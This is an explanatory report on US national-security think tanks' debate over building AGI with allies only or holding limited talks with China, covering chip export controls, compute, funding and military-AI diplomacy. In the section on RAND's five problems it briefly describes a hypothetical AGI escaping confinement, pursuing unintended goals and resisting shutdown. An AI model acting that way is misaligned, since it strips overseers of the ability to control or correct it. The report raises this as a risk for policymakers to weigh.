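# US national-security think tanks on building AGI with allies only or engaging China

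## The choice and the four institutions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks. Definitions vary by author, and there is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies. As AI companies have moved towards AGI, US national-security analysts have asked who the United States should build it with and, above all, what to do about China.

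Broadly, the United States has three options. It could develop AGI with allies and exclude China, or it could bring China into an international project. It could also continue competing with China while talking to Beijing about particular dangers, such as accidents involving military AI. The Trump administration began a dialogue with Beijing in 2026.

Four research institutions influential in Washington have written about this choice: RAND, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). Their analysts mostly argue about how tightly to bind the allies together and how much to discuss with Beijing. Their writing offers little support for a joint AGI project that includes China. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a September digest of the center's work on China, is representative. It lists reports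 on restricting chips and chipmaking tools alongside an article in which Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler urge President Trump to talk to Xi Jinping about military AI. None of the items proposes building AI with China. Shutting China out and talking to it are logically compatible, and Remler evidently thinks a government can do both, since he also co-wrote a report in the digest on stopping Chinese developers from extracting the capabilities of American models.

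Even people who dislike talk of a race tend to ask for less than a joint project. Transformer's critical 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports scientists' calls for the US and China to work on the risks together and to build a global system of oversight for the most advanced models. This shared regulation would go well beyond a hotline, but each country would still build its own systems.

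The allied option has had official backing since at least 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration wrote in its 2025 AI Action Plan that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites both statements, opposes the policy behind them, and doubts that a race to AGI has begun. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out the idea more fully in a 2024 essay, calling it an "entente strategy" and crediting it to a RAND draft. As Transformer summarises it, a group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while denying rivals the key chips. Authoritarian states could then turn to liberal democracy in exchange for the economic benefits, or face a military made superior by AI.

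### Why chips make a coalition conceivable

A plan to keep a technology from a country as large as China has to restrict something the technology depends on. For AI, that is compute, the computing power companies use to train and run their models, which comes mainly from advanced chips in data centres. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Allen said that the largest single cluster in March 2025 held more than 200,000 AI chips and that each leading chip had a market price of $25,000 to $60,000. Export controls are legal limits on selling or giving foreign buyers such chips, the tools that make them, or AI models.

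These limits can work because firms in the United States and partner countries control the hardest steps in chip production. The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. In *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), a CNAS commentary, Egan and Nie point out that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and that the German company Zeiss dominates the precision optics lithography needs. They care more about the machines than the chips because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. A smuggled batch therefore helps China only for a while, whereas a working production line keeps producing more chips.

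Huawei's history shows that China's constraint is in manufacturing chips. In 2019 the Chinese company launched the Ascend 910, an AI chip of the "7 nanometre" generation, and Allen notes that Nvidia did not begin selling one until 2020. Chinese engineers could evidently design such a chip, but TSMC manufactured it, and in 2020 the first Trump administration cut Huawei's chip lines off from TSMC, at least temporarily. SMIC, the most advanced Chinese manufacturer of logic chips, had reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, before the United States blocked such sales. Without one, SMIC has spent years at the 7 nanometre generation. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

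Washington cannot keep chipmaking equipment from China for long without allies. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* argues that China by itself would probably have needed decades to replace the equipment that American firms stopped selling, but might have needed only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The three governments reached an agreement in 2023. The United States also has a means of compulsion, the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over goods made anywhere with American technology, software or equipment.

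According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, which argues for tighter controls on chipmaking tools, the United States already holds roughly 75 percent of the world's AI compute and China 15 percent. On those figures, the United States hardly needs its allies' data centres to stay ahead, but it does need their governments to stop their companies from selling to China. That is a less attractive request, and Egan and Nie report that allies resent giving up Chinese revenue while Washington's 2026 policy allows American firms to sell some advanced chips there.

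The "project" belongs mostly to private companies. Allen expected five American firms to spend more than $450 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone, compared with an inflation-adjusted $326 billion for the whole Apollo programme. The government is not directing this spending. When analysts speak of the United States building AGI with its allies, they usually mean that governments would set the terms on which these companies' chips and models cross borders. They much more rarely propose a state laboratory shared by several countries.

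### The four institutions

RAND is by far the most dependent on government money of the institutions considered here. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 fiscal year, about 71 percent of it from federal agencies, notably the defence and security departments. The private sector supplied $2.9 million. RAND's work on AI has also received philanthropic money, in particular from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a gift of $10.5 million, part of it for a new centre on China and a training programme in technology policy. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records another $6 million. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had discretion over both sums.

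The most relevant RAND authors here are Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, who write for its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, begun in December 2023. Their paper *On the Geopolitics of AGI* defines AGI as "human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks" and asks how the United States should respond to it. Mitre and Predd treat AGI as a technically credible possibility, without claiming that it is imminent, because a government that dismissed it would have no ideas ready if it arrived. They also say that the initiative runs on "debate and disagreement", which is a good reason to attribute RAND papers to their individual authors.

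CSIS is a bipartisan nonprofit that works on a wide range of foreign policy issues. It opened its Wadhwani AI Center in April 2023 with $5 million from Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee, according to CSIS (2023). Gregory Allen, the founding director, came from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He told the Senate that CSIS "does not take policy positions" and that the views in his testimony were his own. Yet The Economist described his reports on chip controls as "very much at the center" of how the United States formed its policy, according to SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*, a conference biography. Allen has since left to run his own research firm. Aalok Mehta, who previously worked on policy at Google and OpenAI, has directed the centre since November 2025.

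Allen's caveat about positions matters because his former colleagues do not all agree with him. He credits export controls with a significant part in keeping the United States ahead. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, also a CSIS publication, accepts that they can delay China but denies that they can secure lasting American leadership. He would pair narrower restrictions with sustained investment at home. Writing that "CSIS supports export controls" would therefore ignore one of the two views.

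CNAS, founded in 2007, is smaller and more narrowly military. It says that it takes no institutional positions and that its publications reflect "the views of their authors alone". It accepts money from individuals, companies, foundations and governments, and publishes a list of donors each year. Stokes wrote its main study of AGI, *Superpowers and AGI*, which covers how the technology might change competition between the United States and China. Janet Egan works mainly on chips and chip controls. Remler writes about the dangers of Chinese models, and in *Red Lines* he argues that policymakers should measure the absolute risks of the systems rather than think in terms of who leads an "AI race".

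SCSP is the youngest of the four and is openly an advocacy organization. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chairs it, and Ylli Bajraktari runs it. Bajraktari told senators that he and Schmidt founded it in 2021 at Henry Kissinger's urging, modeling it on a project that Kissinger and Nelson Rockefeller led in the late 1950s to shape American Cold War strategy. SCSP also continues the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress chartered, with Schmidt as chairman and Bajraktari as executive director. When the commission closed, Schmidt committed his own money to SCSP, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation* page. SCSP's stated mission is to make recommendations that strengthen America's long-term competitiveness. Its papers are therefore closer to an institutional position than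 anything from CNAS or CSIS, and it would be surprising if it recommended a joint project with China.

People often move among these institutions. SCSP's staff list includes a former RAND analyst, a former director of CNAS's technology programme and a former CSIS employee. Michèle Flournoy, a member of SCSP's board of advisers, signed CNAS's 2025 year-end letter to its supporters. Agreement among the four institutions is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their analysts had worked in isolation.

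### The dispute over influence

Transformer's article alleges more than overlapping careers. It argues that technology companies and their backers sold Washington the story of a race with China, and that a cluster of "tech leaders, investors and foundations" appears to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. That cluster includes Schmidt, SCSP, RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. CSIS appears only in an earlier episode, for a sponsored article in The Atlantic that it produced with the defence contractor Booz Allen after China published its AI plan in 2017. The charge does not extend to CNAS.

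The best evidence for it concerns people. In 2021 Schmidt's commission, on which Matheny served, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers. WIRED, as cited by Transformer, later named Matheny among the officials who did the key work on the export controls of October 2022. He now leads RAND, whose analysts write about the effects of those controls. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* relays a Politico report that RAND helped draft the order on AI in the same year that it received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. A RAND spokesman replied that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers, which is true but does not fully answer the report.

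Schmidt's position is the most open to questions about a conflict of interest. In a disclosure form for a House hearing, Schmidt (2023) listed his directorship of SCSP alongside "numerous investments" and roles in technology companies, including Rebellion Defense and SandboxAQ. He may sincerely believe that America must spend more on AI to stay ahead of China, but he also stands to gain if the government agrees.

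Funding is a poorer guide to what the analysts conclude. CSIS's donor list, *Corporations*, puts Nvidia in the $50,000 to $99,999 band and ASML in the next band up. Both companies lose Chinese sales to export controls, and Nvidia has called the controls "misguided", yet Allen argued for them at CSIS for years. Coefficient Giving funds RAND and, as Transformer discloses, is also Transformer's main funder, so one foundation has paid for both the attack and some of the work under attack. These cases suggest that donors are not simply buying conclusions, though they may well have more influence over which subjects get researchers and which people get hired. CNAS tells prospective corporate partners that they will "shape strategic policy conversations", and it is hard to see why a company would pay if that were wholly untrue.

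The institutions give firm assurances of independence. RAND describes its research as "free of commercial, partisan, and ideological bias" whoever sponsors it. CNAS requires a letter for each conditional gift confirming that it keeps full control over the content, and it generally refuses anonymous money but makes exceptions for some individuals. These rules guard against a donor who wants to edit a report, but they can do little about an outlook that the donor and the institution shared before the gift.

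Critics also dispute that China is racing to build AGI, but their case rests on fewer independent voices than it might seem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the paper on which much of Transformer's article draws. The article does offer evidence that readers can check, namely that the Chinese government's AI+ Initiative, its main blueprint for the technology, does not mention AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise its compute. If China is not trying to reach AGI first, a coalition to beat it there is less urgent. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to start racing if the American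 story takes hold.

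## The case for an allied coalition that excludes China

Supporters of a coalition argue that AGI will be central to national power, so it matters which states have it first, and that the states with the most compute are the most likely to build it first. The United States cannot provide that compute alone, they say, because it relies on allies for chip manufacturing and chipmaking tools and may soon need their electricity too. They conclude that the United States should pool these resources with its allies and deny them to China.

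The case for an allied coalition does not strictly require China to be racing towards AGI today. A lead in compute takes years to build, and a government that waits for proof of a race may start too late. SCSP nonetheless insists that the race has begun. Its *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a 2025 memo for President Trump, cites two Beijing research institutes, BAAI and BIGAI, as national programmes that openly aim for AGI. That is thin evidence about a whole country, particularly when China's main AI blueprint does not mention AGI.

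### Why compute might decide it

*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a CNAS report, gives the fullest defence of the claim about compute. Egan accepts that know-how spreads quickly. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, but the compute developers use to train notable models doubles about every five and a half months.

If a Chinese company has an eighth of the American leader's compute and never gets more, it could match today's leading model in two years, after the compute needed to train such a model has halved three times. By then the leader's training runs would be about twenty times as large as they are now, so the Chinese company would still be behind.

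Compute matters after training as well. Recent models do better when they spend longer reasoning about a problem, and a company with more chips can run more copies of its models and more experiments. Some of those experiments help it build the next model, so Egan expects the advantage to compound.

It is less clear how large a lead this gives. Egan acknowledges that DeepSeek's R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and was released a little more than four months later. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, reports that GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in February 2026, came close to matching the American models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on widely used coding tests. A very large lead in chips seems to have produced a lead of months in models. The better argument for compute may therefore be that, if two countries have equally good models, the one that can run many more copies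 is more powerful.

Egan also says that her strategy assumes large amounts of compute will remain central to AI. If returns to scale flatten, or a new design needs far fewer chips, a coalition built around chips would be protecting the wrong resource.

The United States already has most of the world's AI compute, but it would need allied territory as well as allied export laws because its electricity supply is limited. Egan cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that training one leading model may take 5 gigawatts by 2030, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. A RAND estimate is as high as 8 gigawatts. New data centres in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection. American reactors that came online between 2020 and 2025 took more than ten years to build on average, while Chinese ones took under seven.

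### SCSP's two memos

SCSP's AGI memo is mostly a plan for the United States alone. It recommends several government "moonshot" programmes, run in parallel and modelled on efforts such as the Manhattan Project, to acquire AGI for national security. One would put an AGI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region under a general officer. SCSP expects that using a base would speed up permits and give the government ready access. A steering committee reporting to the president would start the programmes within six months, and a national infrastructure bank would attract private capital with low-interest loans and guarantees.

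In addition to chip controls, SCSP recommends strict export limits on source code, hardware designs and training data in its memo. It also wants the officials who work against the spread of chemical and biological weapons to cover AGI, and the president to have options for attacking rival AGI systems. SCSP describes the prize as "dominance for the next century".

SCSP does not estimate the cost of the moonshots. It argues that the country can afford several because AGI is "not a pure hardware game". That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the case, because denying China chips achieves less if hardware is not decisive. If hardware is decisive, however, parallel government programmes would compete for chips and power with American companies that already plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

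SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on Allies & Partners*, also from 2025, proposes ranking partners by what they can contribute and how well they can protect it. The highest-ranked partners would form a group modelled on the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The group's members would develop the most sensitive technologies together and guard them as they now guard top-secret intelligence.

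Under "AGI for Peace", friendly countries with weaker security or fewer resources would receive models with built-in safeguards, or applications that do not expose the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). SCSP suggests tools for running power grids, detecting disease, improving farming and spotting anomalies in public spending. The proposal is named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, under which the United States offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to pursue nuclear weapons.

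Wider partnerships would cover less sensitive technology and critical-mineral mining, and countries could move up the ranking as their abilities grew. SCSP also proposes an allies-only Strategic Competition Bank to pay for digital infrastructure in partner countries, because it thinks the post-war institutions that included rivals no longer serve American interests.

"AGI for Peace" is vague about what recipients would do in return, saying only that they would cooperate on "non-proliferation subjects yet to be determined". Unlike a pledge to renounce nuclear weapons, which is fairly definite, a promise not to build AGI would be hard to write down, let alone check, because nobody agrees on what counts as AGI.

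Japan belongs near the top of the ranking by resources. SCSP points out that it has more than 20 gigawatts of idle nuclear capacity, which could power the largest computing clusters. On the estimates above, that is enough for four 5-gigawatt training runs at once, or two of 8 gigawatts. But Japan is not a member of the Five Eyes, and SCSP makes strong security a condition of sensitive work.

If Japan met that condition, American and Japanese companies could train the most advanced models on power from restarted reactors, and Japan would share in the results. If Japan did not, the United States could still use Japanese electricity for less sensitive work, such as running finished models with safeguards. Japan would then supply scarce electricity but receive roughly what SCSP offers countries with little to contribute. A Japanese government might well refuse that arrangement, especially if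 it first had to persuade voters to accept the restarts. SCSP does not estimate how many reactors could return to service.

Egan would apparently keep the most advanced training out of Japan. She writes that the United States should rely only on Australia and Britain for joint projects of that kind, through AUKUS, the three countries' existing defence partnership. Her precedent is Pine Gap, a secret facility in the Australian outback that the United States and Australia established by treaty in 1966. But neither Australia nor Britain has 20 gigawatts of spare power. Australia would have to build dedicated power supplies, and Egan concedes that Britain has high energy costs, slow permits and local opposition to data centres.

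### Selling compute to everyone else

The Biden administration ranked countries in its January 2025 Framework for AI Diffusion. The rule gave the closest allies almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, shut out adversaries such as China and Russia, and capped what most other countries could buy. Poland's deputy prime minister called his country's exclusion from the top group "incomprehensible". Israel convened an emergency panel, and India prepared to object. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

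Egan thinks the goals were right but the method pushed partners towards building their own systems. She proposes keeping the largest clusters in the United States and its closest allies while helping American companies sell smaller amounts of compute almost everywhere else. Customers can switch AI models fairly easily but cannot cheaply replace a data centre, so the country that builds first may keep the business for decades.

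Egan cites Huawei's success in 5G mobile networks as a warning. Western governments recognised the security risks only after operators had installed the equipment, and Britain's BT estimated that removing its share would cost about $646 million. China cannot yet export advanced AI chips in large quantities, but Egan expects it to do so aggressively once it can.

The safeguards are meant to stop American data centres abroad from serving China or overtaking those at home. Egan calls for strong physical and digital security, checks on who is renting the chips, and measures to prevent chips from being diverted. She also favours chips that can report their location, though the technology needs more development before manufacturers can use it in commercial products.

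The United Arab Emirates would test such a coalition. A deal announced in May 2025 reportedly allows it to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, the national AI company. G42's share of 100,000 chips a year would be half the number in the world's largest cluster as of March 2025. G42 had earlier agreed to give up its Chinese investments as part of a deal with Microsoft, but they reportedly went to another fund controlled by the same sheikh who controls G42.

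Egan answers that the Emirates will accept American conditions because China cannot supply an alternative. This is probably right for now, but it also means the conditions will become harder to enforce as Chinese chips improve.

For allies that make chipmaking tools, joining the coalition means giving up sales to China. In his December 2025 testimony, Allen argued that the loss is smaller than it looks. He quoted the finance chief of ASML, who said in 2024 that the company forecasts demand from the number of silicon wafers the world needs, regardless of which country processes them. If China cannot buy the most advanced tools, factories elsewhere will buy them to make the same chips, while China buys more of the older tools.

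That is a good answer for ASML, which has no competitor for its most advanced machines, but a weaker one for a Japanese or Dutch supplier whose Chinese customers could turn to a Chinese rival. It also doesn't address the complaint that Washington licenses some chip sales to China by US companies while asking allies for restraint.

Some senators want to force allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Compulsion might work, but it would use up the goodwill that Egan's strategy depends on.

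### Chinese self-reliance

Critics argue that the controls push China to build the industry the United States wants to hold back. Allen concedes part of this. American action against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in April 2018 made a "massive impression" on China's leaders. The following year, the memory-chip maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its production, which occupied more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers.

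But a country that wants an industry may not be able to build one, and Allen's best evidence on this point comes from industries that Washington did not restrict. The United States put no export controls on equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates both industries. Tesla trained a Chinese supply chain that now serves its competitors. Allen thinks China has done less well in chipmaking tools mainly because they are far more complex.

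He also imagines the United States offering to sell China nuclear submarines. China, he says, would buy them, copy them as fast as it could and keep funding its own shipyards, and nobody would expect the sales to preserve the American lead.

The submarine example shows that selling China advanced technology would not persuade it to give up its ambition, but not that controls have no effect on the pace of Chinese development. YMTC complicates Allen's argument because it began its campaign out of fear of future American controls, before any significant ones applied to it. This suggests that punishing one Chinese company can prompt others to start similar efforts. Allen's final position allows for this. He says that no American policy would persuade China to abandon self-reliance, so the aim should be to make self-reliance as expensive and complicated as possible.

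He believes the controls have already made a substantial difference. He told senators that without the Biden administration's chip limits, it is "possible, perhaps even likely" that the first cluster of a million AI chips would have been built in China. This is a guess, but comments from Chinese executives give it some support. A vice-president in Tencent's cloud business said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were the most severe problem.

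The coalition looks much better if AGI arrives within a few years, while China is short of chips and the allies have no other supplier. If AGI takes fifteen years, China will have time to build its own tools, and allies who resent the arrangement will have time to find a way out of it.

### Leaks, and the rules of 2025 and 2026

Chips also reach China despite export controls. Egan cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 of them into China in 2024, equal to 70 percent of the largest cluster as of March 2025. One known shipment was worth almost twice the annual enforcement budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls. Huawei used a shell company to obtain more than 2.9 million chips from TSMC. Egan argues that controls still raise China's costs and that the government should fund their enforcement. That is reasonable,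 but controls evaded on this scale cannot have done all that their supporters hoped.

Chinese companies have not needed to smuggle chips to use them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips accessed remotely in Southeast Asia. BIS could have restricted this access by attaching conditions to export licences, but it had not. This is a worse problem for a coalition than smuggling, because the data centres are in the sort of countries that Egan and SCSP hope to draw closer.

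American policy has since moved in both directions. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could ship its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Case-by-case licensing began on 15 January 2026, and the chips face a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States for testing. BIS requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment and the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users.

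*New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that exporters could not credibly make some of the required certifications. It also argues that one restriction will have a perverse effect. Because Chinese companies may not use the licensed chips in data centres abroad, all of those chips will serve AI work inside China and Chinese-made chips will be free for export, which is close to the opposite of what Egan recommends.

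The government then began to close gaps in its chip export controls, including one it had created. According to Quartz (2026), its decision not to enforce the Diffusion Framework raised doubts about sales to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that these sales still needed a licence wherever the subsidiary was (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

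The larger step came on 16 November 2026, with a rule on remote access. BIS (2026) announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the details:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.
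- The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. On Nvidia's published specifications, that is roughly 760 H200s, a tiny fraction of a leading cluster.
- Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

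The rule took effect on 19 November. It addresses the objection about rented chips fairly directly, but it also puts new restrictions on Brazil. Egan had named Brazil as one of the countries to court, though she also recommended keeping China from accessing large amounts of compute there. The rule formally removes most of the Diffusion Framework, including the export classification for model weights, so the administration has moved away from the strict controls on weights that SCSP proposed.

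Enforcement also depends on relations with Beijing. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Associated Press reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting late, and that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Allies that are giving up Chinese sales for the coalition have probably noticed these accusations.

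Chip rules cannot be used to recall models that China has already released. Remler counts seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, many of which anyone can download and run. He reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. He therefore wants the State Department to meet monthly with a core group of allies to share what they know about Chinese AI and act together. He also wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. By June 2026, Commerce had published three assessments, all weeks or months late.

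Egan makes an exception for safety, writing that global standards should eventually include China because an accident with unsafe AI there could harm Americans, just as a pandemic that began abroad did.

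## The case for limited talks with China

The United States would still face some dangers from AI even if it led in the technology. A terrorist could misuse a model built in either country, a Chinese system could escape its operators' control, or one government could attack because it misread the other. Some analysts therefore want Washington to discuss these dangers with Beijing, without sharing American models or selling China more chips.

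### RAND's five problems

RAND's analysis begins with five problems that AGI would pose for national security. Mitre (2025) presented them to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, drawing them from a paper he and Predd had published the month before.

The first problem is that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", a military capability that gives its owner a decisive advantage. Mitre's example is a system that finds and exploits weaknesses in an enemy's cyberdefences so well that the enemy could not launch a cyberattack in return. The enemy might still have nuclear weapons, so this advantage could be less decisive than it sounds.

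AGI could also change the balance of power more gradually, as armed forces learn to use it. It might favour large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones, or make it easier to find forces than to hide them. Mitre cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's view that adopting a technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it. If so, a Chinese military that got AGI a year after the US but reorganised around it faster could gain the advantage.

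AGI could also act as a "malicious mentor", explaining each step in making a dangerous weapon to people without expertise. Mitre accepts that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one. But he thinks progress in related fields is making the practical steps easier too, and AI agents could carry out some of them.

AGI might also become an independent actor. A system with advanced programming skills could escape the computers its developers meant to confine it to, pursue goals they did not intend and resist their attempts to switch it off.

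Finally, the pursuit of AGI could itself cause a war. Governments would act on their beliefs about a rival's progress and intentions, which might be wrong. Mitre told the senators that leading labs in both countries were "in hot pursuit of AGI". Critics dispute this in China's case, but his argument about instability does not depend on China actually racing, because a false belief that the other side is racing can be as dangerous as a real race.

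In a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warned that progress on one of the five problems can make another worse. Suppose the United States starts building AGI on a military base, as SCSP recommends, to get a wonder weapon before China does. Chinese intelligence would probably notice the construction, the demand for electricity and the general in charge, but would not know how close the project was to success. If Chinese leaders thought that success would leave them defenceless, they would have a reason to sabotage the site while they still could. The project would then have made war more likely, even as it reduced the chance of a Chinese wonder weapon. Telling Beijing about the project might calm those fears, but it might also show Chinese hackers what to steal.

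Mitre suggested using the five problems to judge whether the next National Defense Strategy was ready for AGI. He did not tell the senators who should build it. A national programme, an allied coalition or some other arrangement could in principle pass that test. But a plan whose only merit is that America builds AGI first would do badly, because it does not address terrorists with a capable model or a system that its developers cannot control.

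### Where the two countries' interests meet

Michael Chase and William Marcellino, also of RAND, examined the same five problems in August 2025 and asked where Washington and Beijing have reasons to fight, compete or cooperate. They think AGI could make conflict more likely but could also give both governments reasons to reduce the risk. They also think some cooperation would probably benefit both, but that it will require deliberate diplomacy. They propose working groups, Track 1.5 talks that include both serving officials and outside experts, and confidence-building measures. Confidence-building measures are limited steps, such as a hotline, that make misunderstandings less likely without restricting anyone's forces or technology.

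The common interest between the United States and China is clearest when the danger comes from neither government. A virus that a terrorist made with AI could spread to both countries, and an AI system that escaped in Shanghai could damage American networks as easily as Chinese ones. Both governments also want to avoid an unintended war. But they will mostly compete over gradual shifts in power, since each wants its own forces to adapt faster than the other's.

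Wonder weapons are the hardest subject for talks because a government that expected a decisive advantage from one would have little reason to disclose it or give it up, and its rival would have little basis for trusting a promise to do either.

Even when the two countries share an interest, acting on it can be awkward. To help China stop its models from teaching people to make viruses, American experts might have to describe the requests that got past their own safeguards. Those descriptions would be just as useful to someone who wanted to make a virus. The experts could more safely discuss how to organise a test than what it found.

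Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends a modest exchange between technical specialists in the two governments. They would meet often and share information, plans and research on how to assess AI models and reduce their risks, without bargaining over concessions. The two governments could eventually discuss limits on what companies may release, but only after rebuilding a minimum of trust.

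A 2026 RAND paper makes an even more modest proposal. According to the summary in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), its author starts from the premise that the United States benefits from keeping open the option of working with China later, and proposes five lines of effort to preserve that option.

The case for limited talks is easier to accept than the case for cooperating now, because it does not require trusting Beijing today. A serious accident could make both governments want to cooperate within days. If their officials had never met, or never agreed on what basic terms meant, they would have to start from nothing.

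### Stokes and Remler on military AI

Stokes and Remler argue in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), written shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, that talks should start with military AI. They call it the "most tractable" of the AI issues because both governments want to avoid unintended escalation.

They think talks on other subjects would revive old disputes. Distrust over Covid-19 and Beijing's use of AI against dissidents would complicate talks on misuse. American and Chinese companies are competing for the same customers, and the two governments, with their different political systems, have different ideas about how to handle the social disruption AI may cause. If this is right, terrorist misuse of AI may be a poor first topic, even though both governments fear it.

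Talks could build on a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans, rather than AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Stokes and Remler wanted Trump to reaffirm this and have experts work out what it means in practice.

The second part matters because a president could make the final decision but rely entirely on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles. The 2024 understanding, as they describe it, covers the decision but does not settle how much of the preceding work AI may do. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also wants to build on the understanding, by extending it to other nuclear powers such as Britain.

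Stokes and Remler would then extend the talks to conventional weapons. They ask what would happen if an AI system launched a cyberattack against the wrong target, or if an autonomous drone ship from one country collided with one from the other. The side that suffered the damage would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident, and would be more likely to judge correctly if the two militaries had already discussed how such weapons behave.

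But a government could also pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction. To disprove that claim, the other side might want to see records from the weapon, which no military would hand over willingly. Talks in advance could at least establish what evidence each side would expect.

Stokes and Remler hope the two countries could eventually agree on norms. They suggest that Trump and Xi start from the American principles for military AI in a 2023 international framework, which 54 other countries support, and order their militaries to work out the details.

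They also argue that the United States would negotiate from strength because it has used AI in its campaigns against Venezuela and Iran, while China's military AI remains untested. But a Chinese general might reasonably conclude from this that his forces should catch up before they accept any rules.

Critics say that diplomacy encourages American officials to accommodate Beijing. Stokes and Remler reply that diplomacy also lets officials deliver firm messages, and that China is easier to deter if it knows how the United States would respond to a particular act.

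This is a fair answer to the objection that talking is itself a sign of weakness, but a weaker one to the worry that officials will put off other measures to keep a summit friendly. Trump's remark about why Lutnick may have delayed the chip rules gives that worry some support.

Sceptics also expect an agreement to bind the United States more than China, because China breaks its promises. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Stokes and Remler concede that Beijing has a poor record of keeping such deals. They reply that Washington already has a policy on the military use of AI, so its diplomats can press China to behave responsibly without accepting new limits on American forces.

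If the United States gives up nothing new, it loses little when China cheats, but it also gains little from a Chinese promise it cannot check. The reply therefore supports meetings and hotlines better than it supports pledges about how each side's weapons will operate. The United States would know at once if China stopped answering a hotline, but it might never find out that a Chinese drone had chosen its own target.

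Stokes and Remler write that, at best, talks could keep AI from setting off a crisis and help leaders stop one from becoming a war. They add that if China withdraws or grandstands, other countries will at least see which side was unreasonable.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi had done little together on AI before 2026. China raised the subject when they met in South Korea in October 2025, but Stokes and Remler report that the leaders did not discuss it in depth and that no further talks followed.

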